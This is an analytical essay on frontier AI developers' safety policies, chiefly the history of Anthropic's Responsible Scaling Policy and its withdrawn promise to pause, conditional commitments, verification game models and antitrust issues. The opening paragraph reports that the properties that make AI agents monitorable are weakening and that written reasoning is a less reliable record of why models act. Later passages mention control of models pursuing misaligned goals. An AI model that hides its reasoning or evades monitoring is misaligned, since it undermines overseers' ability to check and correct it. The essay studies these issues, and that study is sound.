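Monitoring a model in use is the obvious fallback when tests are doubtful, but it is also becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) finds that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Mowshowitz also points to Anthropic's admission that its training had repeatedly put grading pressure on models' written reasoning, which makes that reasoning a less reliable record of why they act.

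### Which findings have stopped a release?

There is no clear public case of a frontier developer abandoning a finished model because it could not rule out losing control of it. OpenAI came closest when it paused its staff's access to the model built to work alone for long periods, but it was responding to failures it had already seen rather than to uncertainty about control. Mythos reached the public after four months. Model 2 might be an exception, though Mowshowitz suggests several other good reasons for withholding it. It may be too specialised or too dangerous for customers, or its release might speed up Anthropic's rivals. Companies may also have dropped other models without telling anyone, since even Model 2 is known only because Anthropic chose to describe it.

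One way to tell whether uncertainty affected a decision is to ask what the developer would have done without it. If Anthropic had been sure that Opus 4 could not help make weapons, it could have released the model with its ordinary protections. With the same certainty about ChatGPT agent, OpenAI would not have needed to treat it as "High". Uncertainty therefore changed both decisions. But if Anthropic had felt certain enough in August to keep its rating at "very low", its staff would probably have used Model 2 in the same way. Readers learned of that doubt, and some may act on it, but it does not seem to have changed the decision.

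Doubts about misuse have been much easier to act on than the doubts about control that Hubinger and Pachocki expressed, partly because a company worried about weapons can filter its model's answers and still sell the model. There is no equally easy remedy for losing control, because closer monitoring depends on methods that are weakening, and the sure remedy is not to use the model at all.

A threshold is supposed to help with this by committing the developer to a burdensome response before it has a finished model to lose. Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally. He would expect a developer to revise a threshold, or find some way to ignore the result, if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless. If an obviously risky model stayed just below the line, he would expect the developer to act as if it had crossed. He thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions about what to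 release and when have looked good so far. But he would like them to honour their thresholds even when doing so seems pointless, because a company in a hurry to release a model will usually find a reason to discount the result.

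## Promises to pause, and why Anthropic withdrew its own

A developer can admit that it doesn't know how to control its future models and still deny that it is reckless, if it has promised to stop when it can't show that the next model is safe. An if-then commitment is such a promise. It says that if a model reaches a specified capability, the developer won't proceed until specified safeguards are in place. The developer doesn't have to predict today whether those safeguards will work, but it does have to recognise when it needs them and then keep its word.

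Anthropic published the first such promise by a frontier developer in September 2023, as part of a policy. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's response to the British government, said that Anthropic was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and that the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Anthropic withdrew that commitment on 24 February 2026.

### The parts of an if-then commitment

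In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels, the American standards for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 was for harmless systems such as a chess program. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at ASL-2, and ASL-3 was for models that could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe. The policy required Anthropic to have certain protections ready before it trained an ASL-3 model, because somebody might steal it, and further protections before anyone used it.

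Anthropic committed, in bold type on the second page, "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures for the relevant level.

Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It designed the tests to trigger when a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test could have at most four times as much effective compute by the next, which would still leave it a factor of 1.5 below that level.

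If a test gave a warning before the protections were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the warning was false. If the warning was correct, training could not resume until the company had defined the next level and put that level's protections in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock away its weights, and senior staff would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause in model training".

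Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency. For example, a rogue state might be scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

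### How the promise changed up to version 2.2

In version 2.0 (2024), Anthropic stated the promise more simply. It would not train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic repeated it in versions 2.1 (March 2025) and 2.2 (May 2025). The rules behind the promise had changed considerably since 2023.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) |
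|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold for ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to replicate itself | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction, or can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic |
| Test | Set tests, with a sixfold margin | A written case that the model is far enough below the threshold. If Anthropic can't make the case, it treats the model as having crossed |
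| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training | Use interim measures that give the same assurance. If none will do, withdraw the model or delete its weights. Pause the training of equally capable models until security is adequate |
| Who decides | Mostly the written procedure, with senior staff deciding whether to delete a model | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body |
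| Exception for rivals | Extreme emergency only | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |

Some of these changes made the policy more cautious. Version 1.0 let Anthropic rely on a model not triggering a test, but under version 2.2 it had to show that the model was safe enough for the lower level. The requirement closest to the problem of control was also new. Before using a model that could replace a junior researcher, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks from "models pursuing misaligned goals" to acceptable levels.

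Other changes weakened the promise. The exception for rivals, once limited to a global emergency, now covered situations that could easily arise in ordinary competition. Anthropic still promised to rehearse a pause but no longer mentioned arranging its finances for one. It also dropped one requirement and narrowed another shortly before it would have had to meet them. In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. It dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before it first activated the ASL-3 protections, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. In May, the month it activated those protections, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by employees with access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people misusing a model without safeguards,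 and that they were more likely to bypass Claude's safeguards than to steal the model.

Both explanations are plausible, but a company that wanted to avoid the inconvenience would have made the same changes and could have given the same reasons.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had different rules for what to do if safeguards were not ready. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to keep developing a model with "High" capability but not to deploy it until the safeguards are adequate. For a model with "Critical" capability, safeguards must also be adequate during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified what would be adequate.

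Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 allowed general release only if an internal body accepted the case that the model was safe. The company might pause deployment or further development if the available safeguards were not enough, but it did not promise to.

As written, OpenAI's rule for its most dangerous category was about as strict as the promise that Anthropic later withdrew, while Google DeepMind left much more to its own judgement. OpenAI also allowed itself an exception if rivals were careless, and each company could rewrite its own framework.

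### Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0

In version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved the stricter safeguards into its recommendations for the industry and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It replaced its promise to pause with regular public risk reports, a list of safety goals and some commitments that depend on what rivals do.

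Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing its promise was a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so if Anthropic paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic would also lose its ability to do safety research if it paused. It said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, and repeated that sentence in version 3.4 in July.

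Anthropic therefore gave up the promise because of a forecast about its rivals. Changing the rule early has some merit, because a company that changes a rule while a finished model is waiting for release is much more likely to be doing it for the sake of the release. But version 2.2 already had an exception for careless rivals, so fear of them alone doesn't explain why Anthropic also had to drop the promise.

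The company gave further reasons in its announcement of the new policy (2026). One was that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

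Anthropic could follow its own rule even when it was unsure whether a model was dangerous. In 2025 it treated one such model as dangerous and added the safeguards. But the company found that its doubts made "a weak external case" for asking other developers and governments to act. Uncertainty also makes such a rule more expensive, because the developer has to add safeguards, or pause, for some models that are in fact harmless.

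Anthropic also said that any single company might be unable to provide the safeguards for more advanced models. It cited a RAND report, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

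That was an honest choice, but the reason counts against withdrawing the promise at least as much as for it. A promise to stop if safeguards are not ready is most needed when they can't be made ready. Anthropic had also foreseen the difficulty, warning in version 1.0 that the higher levels might require research breakthroughs and that it was generally impossible at the time to give evidence that a model was safe. It says it had hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time models reached those levels. It did not make the promise conditional on that help, but it now cites the lack of help as a reason for withdrawing the promise.

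In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund add a reason that concerns honesty. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause. That gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it, and could have made the company less willing to recognise the dangers the policy was meant to address.

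### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Few of the critics say that Anthropic should have kept the promise no matter what. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" given what Anthropic was trying to do. He thought the company was right to abandon it, but also that people who break promises should answer for it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes him and largely agrees. He thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, which he considers more honest than quietly breaking the promise later, but says that people had relied on the promise.

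Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In an earlier public exchange, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the sentence in bold and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". After the withdrawal, he said he had meant only that the policy made clear where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

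Hubinger's explanation fits the wording of his replies, and Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy. But the critics can also point to version 1.0, where Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a level or slightly changing the tests. It mentioned substantially loosening the policy only in connection with an extreme emergency. A careful reader in 2023 would have expected Anthropic to change the details but keep its promise to pause.

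Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments held only in a favourable environment. He accused the company of using them to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider harder regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, rejected some of this but conceded a good deal. He said much of version 1.0, and many statements by staff in 2023 and 2024, had presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than made sense, and that this showed poor judgement, including his own. He agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. On regulation, he said the aim had been to show that if-then rules worked so that governments could turn them into law.

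Thomas also recalled that staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. This makes Anthropic look worse, because it published the old promise again that March and May without telling readers it was considering a different approach. It doesn't show bad faith, since companies discuss many ideas they never adopt, and Mowshowitz says he has confirmation that the board approved the change only "very recently". But anyone who joined or supported the company in 2025 because of the promise could reasonably have wanted to know about the discussions.

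There is better evidence of what Anthropic's staff said about the promise than of what other people did because of it. Ruben Bloom recalls employees citing first a supposed commitment not to push the frontier, and then the scaling policy, as reasons to worry less about the company. His testimony supports the claim that people used the promise to reassure others, but showing that a particular law failed or a particular investor invested because of it would take more evidence. Other critics never relied on the promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the faintest confidence in it.

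Some of Anthropic's defenders barely accept that it broke a promise. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that the company was not making "any kind of U-turn", according to Mowshowitz. That is hard to reconcile with the documents, because Anthropic had promised to stop if it could not make its models safe enough, and it later dropped that promise. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic employee, has a better defence. He says the company misjudged how favourable politics would be by 2026, and that its new commitments still have some force because outsiders can check more of them.

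Williams and Freund describe three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, which in its view would have meant falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception for rivals, but this would have given it a motive to argue that its own models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

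Their first reaction was rather negative, and they still see serious drawbacks. They think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, whereas a report in which the company admits to high risk and then justifies deployment will attract much less attention. They count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic's, and fear that some will use its retreat to excuse their own without offering more transparency. They also think that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation. They are less concerned about the lost promise partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

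Their defence of version 3.0 is therefore rather uncomfortable for the company. If informed outsiders already doubted that Anthropic would pause, dropping the promise reduced safety only a little, but the promise had also never been a good answer to the charge of recklessness. Besides the three options, Anthropic could have kept the promise and let someone outside the company decide whether careless rivals justified an exception. This would have reduced its incentive to play down its own risk, though in early 2026 it might have been hard to find anyone qualified and willing to decide.

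### Binding a later self

Ulysses' plan worked because he had ordered his crew to ignore him if he begged them to untie him. Anthropic's policy gave nobody a similar power to hold the company to its promise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who would have had to order an expensive pause, could also propose changing the policy so that they didn't have to. The board could approve the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no veto.

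A promise that its maker can rewrite will hold only as long as the maker would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. In 2023 Anthropic was fairly small and had relatively little to lose from a pause, so the promise was easy to make. By 2026 a pause would have put far more revenue at risk, as well as Anthropic's place near the front of the field. Anthropic lost some trust among people who follow AI safety closely when it broke the promise, but investors do not seem to have minded, since they valued it above OpenAI three months later. A developer has more to lose from a pause as it becomes more successful, and nothing ensures that the penalty for breaking the promise grows at the same rate.

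Outsiders can foresee this and discount the promise from the start, so a developer that means to keep its word gets too little credit for making it. If some people believe the promise anyway, a developer gets too much credit.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, makes a serious argument against binding commitments. He argues that developers know too little to choose them wisely, so a rigid promise may force them into something harmful. Suppose a promise to pause binds on ten occasions, and pausing would make the world safer on seven and more dangerous on three. A developer that can't break the promise pauses every time and is wrong three times. A developer that can rewrite it avoids those three mistakes, but it may also persuade itself to carry on in some of the seven cases where it should stop. If it does so more than three times, the flexible policy makes more mistakes than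 the rigid one. If wrongly carrying on is ten times as bad as wrongly pausing, doing so even once makes the flexible policy worse.

The case for flexibility therefore depends on how well the developer will judge when money and position are at stake. An if-then commitment was attractive because outsiders would not have to trust that judgement. Mowshowitz finds only statements of intent in version 3.0, and likewise concludes that people can either trust Anthropic's leaders to decide well or not. He has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost to itself. Anthropic has left open the possibility of a pause, saying in version 3.4 that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases that its remaining commitments don't cover.

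A promise that the developer can rewrite still has some value. Anthropic says its old policy led it to build better filters against biological misuse, because staff treated the safeguards as a condition of launching new models. The promise worked because the target was achievable and meeting it was easier than explaining a failure. There is no known case of such a promise working when the developer could comply only by pausing.

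### What happens to decisions that the promise justified

While the promise stood, Anthropic could defend building one model without knowing whether it could control the next. Suppose that a model is worth +10 to the world and lets its developer build a stronger one, and that there is a 50% chance that adequate safeguards for the stronger model will be ready in time. With them, the stronger model is worth +50. Without them, building it is worth −200 and stopping is worth 0. (The numbers are illustrative.) If the developer is certain to keep its promise, building the first model is worth

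10 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 0 = 35.

If it is certain to go ahead regardless, the value is

10 + 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 200 = −65.

This defence of building the first model works only if the developer is more than 65% likely to keep its promise. Anyone who thought in 2023 that Anthropic was 90% likely to pause when required could accept it, but someone who put the chance at 30% could not, even if they agreed with Anthropic about everything else.

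The withdrawal can't change what it was reasonable to believe in 2023. A man who drinks at a party because he has booked a taxi home has not done wrong merely because the taxi fails to come, though he would do wrong if he then drove. But drinking would have been wrong if he had known all along that he would probably drive. The withdrawal is evidence that Anthropic was less likely to pause than its statements had suggested, and the company was better placed than anyone else to estimate that likelihood. Thomas, for one, says he had been fairly open for a while about thinking a unilateral pause relatively unlikely.

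Withdrawing the promise weakens the case for only some of Anthropic's earlier decisions. The case for releasing Claude Opus 4 doesn't depend on what the company would do about later models, because Anthropic added protections with that release and has kept them. But other decisions, such as working at the frontier before anyone knew how to make the later models safe, or asking people to rely on voluntary rules for the time being, were ones Anthropic defended by citing what it would do later. To defend those decisions now, it has to rely on a claim it was already making before the first version of the policy, that others would build the technology anyway and build it worse. That claim can at most show that the company adds little to the total risk or reduces it, whereas the promise covered the absolute risk from Anthropic's own models, whatever rivals did.

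Nobody has shown that Anthropic has since trained a model that the old promise would have stopped, though it may have come close. Version 2.2 required at least security against theft by states for any model that could help double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic kept a similar threshold in version 3.0 and has revised it since. METR found that the mid-July models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If the old rule had still applied, and Anthropic had treated doubt as it did in 2025, it would have had to provide that security, stop, or publicly invoke the exception for rivals. Under version 3.4, it could continue if it explained its reasoning.

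## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what other developers did, it made some narrower promises that depend on what they do. Much of what the industry has offered since then is also a promise to hold back if others do. Such a conditional commitment avoids the usual objection to pausing alone, which is that careless rivals would take the lead. But a developer that expects its rivals never to meet the condition can make the promise without expecting to hold back.

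### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic lists its conditional commitments in Appendix A of version 3.4 of its scaling policy.

| Scenario | Condition | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
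| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it can |
| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay anything |

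Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times their cost, or if AI's contribution to research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace turns a ninefold yearly gain from computing power and better methods into an 81-fold gain. In July the company added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI were only making up for a slowdown that had other causes. In August it said it had not reached the threshold. Unless it expected to do so imminently, neither of the promises that can require a delay was yet in force.

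Those two promises also leave out probably the most likely situation, in which at least one rival is close behind and Anthropic can't tell whether that rival is being careful. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. To have clear evidence of a lead, Anthropic would also need to know what its rivals had built but not released, which could include an equivalent of Model 2 that Anthropic has never heard of.

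Even if Anthropic had a clear lead, pausing would use it up. Suppose Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival that kept going at full speed, and that Anthropic considered a lead of less than one month insignificant. The promise would then delay Anthropic by two months at most, whereas Amodei hopes to gain a year or two.

The promise to match careful competitors binds Anthropic only once all its serious rivals can show that they have contained the risk, so a single rival that is careless, or that keeps its safety work secret, is enough to prevent it from applying. If every developer adopted the same clause, none would have to go first, and all of them would be keeping their word even if none was careful.

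Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will have to use its best judgement. Under the current commitments, it can continue when it is unsure about its rivals. It could instead have promised to hold back unless it had clear evidence that a careless rival was close, so that doubt would favour caution. It treated doubt about Claude Opus 4 in roughly that way in 2025.

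### Going ahead on the ground of marginal risk

Outside these scenarios, Anthropic can go ahead even when the danger is high, but it has to follow a special procedure. The procedure applies if the company determines that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and if it justifies continuing partly on the ground of marginal risk. Its Risk Report must then cover four further subjects:

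- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- any benefits of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier, including benefits to safety research and policy
- what it has done to make the public aware of the risk and to encourage appropriate regulation

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

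This is an improvement on version 2.2, under which the executives only had to inform the trust. The trust can now reject the argument that others would build the technology anyway, at least when Anthropic relies on it heavily. But Anthropic decides whether the absolute risk is high and how large a role marginal risk played, and so whether the trust gets a vote. The board could also remove the requirement later, since it only has to consult the trust before changing the policy.

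Anthropic defines marginal risk by comparing the risks from its own systems with those "unavoidably posed" by other AI systems. The word "unavoidably" is too strong, because rivals may be taking some of those risks to keep up with Anthropic. An outside reviewer could point this out, but the policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information. The trust can request a review in other cases.

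### OpenAI's exception and its offer to stop competing

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to weaken its safeguards if a rival released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that weakening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

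Anthropic's Appendix A requires more of the company when its rivals are careful, while OpenAI's clause allows OpenAI to do less when even one rival is careless. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 8 out of 10 and the rival's scored 3, OpenAI could lower its own almost to 3, provided it judged that this would add little to the total risk. But two developers that both honoured the clause could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to remain the safer of the two.

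Two other developers made similar allowances in February 2025. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols in its safety framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. One test in Meta's framework was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so a model could seem less dangerous if a rival already offered the same capability.

In its charter, OpenAI makes a more generous promise, to stop competing with a careful rival that nears AGI first and help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within the next two years. This condition should be easier to meet than the condition for a joint pause, because it requires only one suitable rival rather than all of them. But OpenAI would judge whether the rival was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" enough, and there is no public sign that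 it has ever thought any rival was. A developer that justifies competing by claiming to be more careful than its rivals is unlikely to conclude that one of them should get there first.

### Why verification matters more than goodwill

Suppose two developers each get 4 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. This is an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause as long as the other does. If *q* is the chance that the rival pauses, then:

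- pausing is worth 4 × *q* + 0 × (1 − *q*), or 4*q*
- racing is worth 3 × *q* + 1 × (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*

Pausing is better once *q* exceeds one half.

A rival's goodwill may not be enough to raise *q*, the chance that it pauses, above 50%. The rival will pause only if it wants a joint pause and also trusts the developer to take part. If there is a 90% chance that it wants one, and a 50% chance that it would then trust the developer, *q* is 45%. Racing is worth 1.9 and pausing 1.8, so the developer races. Even if the rival were certain to want a joint pause, *q* would rise only to 50%, where the two choices are worth the same. If the chance that it wants one stayed at 90% but the chance of trust rose to 60%, *q* would be 54% and the developer would pause. Two developers that both want to stop may therefore keep racing if neither is confident enough that the other will pause.

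Verification gives developers better evidence of what their rivals are doing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is pausing. A public promise from the rival should not change that estimate if a rival that meant to race would make the same promise. But suppose an inspector catches 80% of secret racing and never raises a false alarm. After a clean inspection, the chance that the rival is pausing rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), or about 77%. Pausing is then worth 3.1 and racing 2.5.

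Quick detection also reduces the harm from misplaced trust. A developer that learns within weeks that its rival is racing can resume work, and might end up with 0.8 instead of 0. Pausing is then worth 0.8 + 3.2*q*, which is better than racing when *q* exceeds one sixth. With good enough monitoring, a developer could reasonably pause even if it thought its rival would probably cheat.

More rivals make a pause harder to arrange. If a developer has four rivals who decide independently, and the pause fails unless all of them join, each must be about 84% likely to join for there to be a 50% chance that all four do.

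Verification doesn't help if a rival doesn't want a joint pause. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A joint pause might be worth only 2.5 to a company that was behind, compared with 3 for catching up while the leader paused. That company would race even if it were certain the leader would pause. A leader that wants everyone to slow down may therefore have to offer its rivals something, such as pausing for longer than it asks them to.

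### Amodei's plan and what Anthropic has done

The first step in Amodei's September plan is verification. Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and called on governments to require those rivals to take it too.

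In the next step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the last step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei does not insist on this order.

In November he proposed five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, summarises them:

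- **Risk assessments** whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and not just at release.
- **Testing and auditing** by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block internal training as well as releases.
- **Embedded evaluators** in every frontier developer.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement**, meaning a waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help improve the next one.
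- **Pacing**, through capability thresholds that block the training or deployment of models without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei also announced several steps that Anthropic was taking alone. The best known is its 14-day wait, which does not apply to safety and security work. The company has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Lotz reports that no security incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if needed. According to Parekh, Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of the dozens who had already moved.

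| Step | Does it depend on others? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | No | At work since October |
| 14-day wait | No | Adopted as an experiment |
| Delay to pretraining | No | Under way, until January at least |
| Pause in general releases | No | In force until the filters improve |
| Joint standards and limits on pace | Yes, on rivals and democratic governments | Companies have agreed to meet about standards, but not to limit their pace |
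| Global coordination | Yes, on China and other states | The White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China |
| The five legal principles | Yes, on lawmakers | Proposed |

Anthropic has therefore carried out or started the steps it could take alone, and the plan now depends mostly on other people. Parekh notes that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could end them more easily than if a law required them. Still, the delay to pretraining is better evidence that the company will hold back than anything in Appendix A, because Anthropic delayed even though none of the appendix's conditions required it to.

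The 14-day wait is much less impressive. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so the wait Anthropic has adopted alone is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it wants for everyone. Häggström compared the September plan to a car in fog slowing from 90 km/h to 50, but he now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would take six more generations to reach a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, much closer to the year or two that Amodei wants. The real delay could be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using older models during each wait.

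Even if Amodei is right that a slowdown of that length is needed, Anthropic is not slowing down that much on its own. It can reply that it would lose the lead if it waited 60 days per generation and others did not. If so, most of the safety he hopes for depends on the cooperation of rivals and lawmakers.

### What the other companies have agreed to

The first responses were mostly supportive. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down. She adds that OpenAI had delayed its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards. Parekh lists Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the early supporters, while Huang disagreed.

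Musk replied with an endorsement but did not commit his company to anything. OpenAI's clearest commitment is still Pachocki's vague promise to withhold scaling "as needed", which is stronger than Anthropic's Appendix A in one respect, because it does not depend on rivals. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Altman has also said OpenAI will delay going public until it can "make confident safety decisions". This suggests that he takes the problem seriously, but the delay need not slow OpenAI's research, since the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

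On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the whole arrangement. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

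None of these terms limits how fast a company can develop AI. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

The signatories did not make their commitments depend on one another, so none of them can use a rival's carelessness as an excuse. But Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. Signing therefore gave each company little evidence of what the others would sacrifice. Outside auditors could provide better evidence, but the accord does not give them the employee-like access that Amodei wants. The accord also makes each company responsible for its own technology, which is a reasonable way to prevent accidents within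 a company but does not help companies slow down together.

### The antitrust problem

A company that offers to slow down if its rivals do comes close to proposing an agreement that American law may forbid. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which could include a deal between competitors to improve their products more slowly. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging such a deal. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their case from the companies' public statements. Anthropic's Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Altman had said that his company would not wait for one.

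The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would reduce what subscribers get for their money. According to Vanderpool, a Substack writer, they also cite the employees' open letter of July. The suit may fail, since several companies can support the same idea without agreeing to anything. But it gives the companies' lawyers a reason to discourage the clear, specific promises that would let each company rely on the others.

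AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so they can slow down together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration suspects the companies want protection from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable because a joint slowdown could also protect the leading companies' profits, but that would not make the danger from AI less real.

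The companies may not need a broad antitrust exemption for much of what they want to do. The lawyer Miller argues in a commentary, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Amodei says only that some forms of coordination are legally difficult. If they are right, antitrust law is a poor excuse for failing to agree on common tests or accept outside evaluators, but a better one for failing to agree on a speed limit. A law imposing the limit would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would not have to make a deal with each other.

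### When a conditional promise helps the case for proceeding

A conditional promise makes proceeding more defensible only if the promise makes a better outcome more likely. Suppose a joint pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5% but can't happen without a certain developer. That developer's promise to pause with its rivals lowers the expected risk by 5 percentage points if they are certain to join, but by only 0.1 points if there is a 2% chance that they will. If the developer's own efforts raise that chance from 2% to 20%, the reduction grows to 1 point, and 0.9 points of it come from those efforts.

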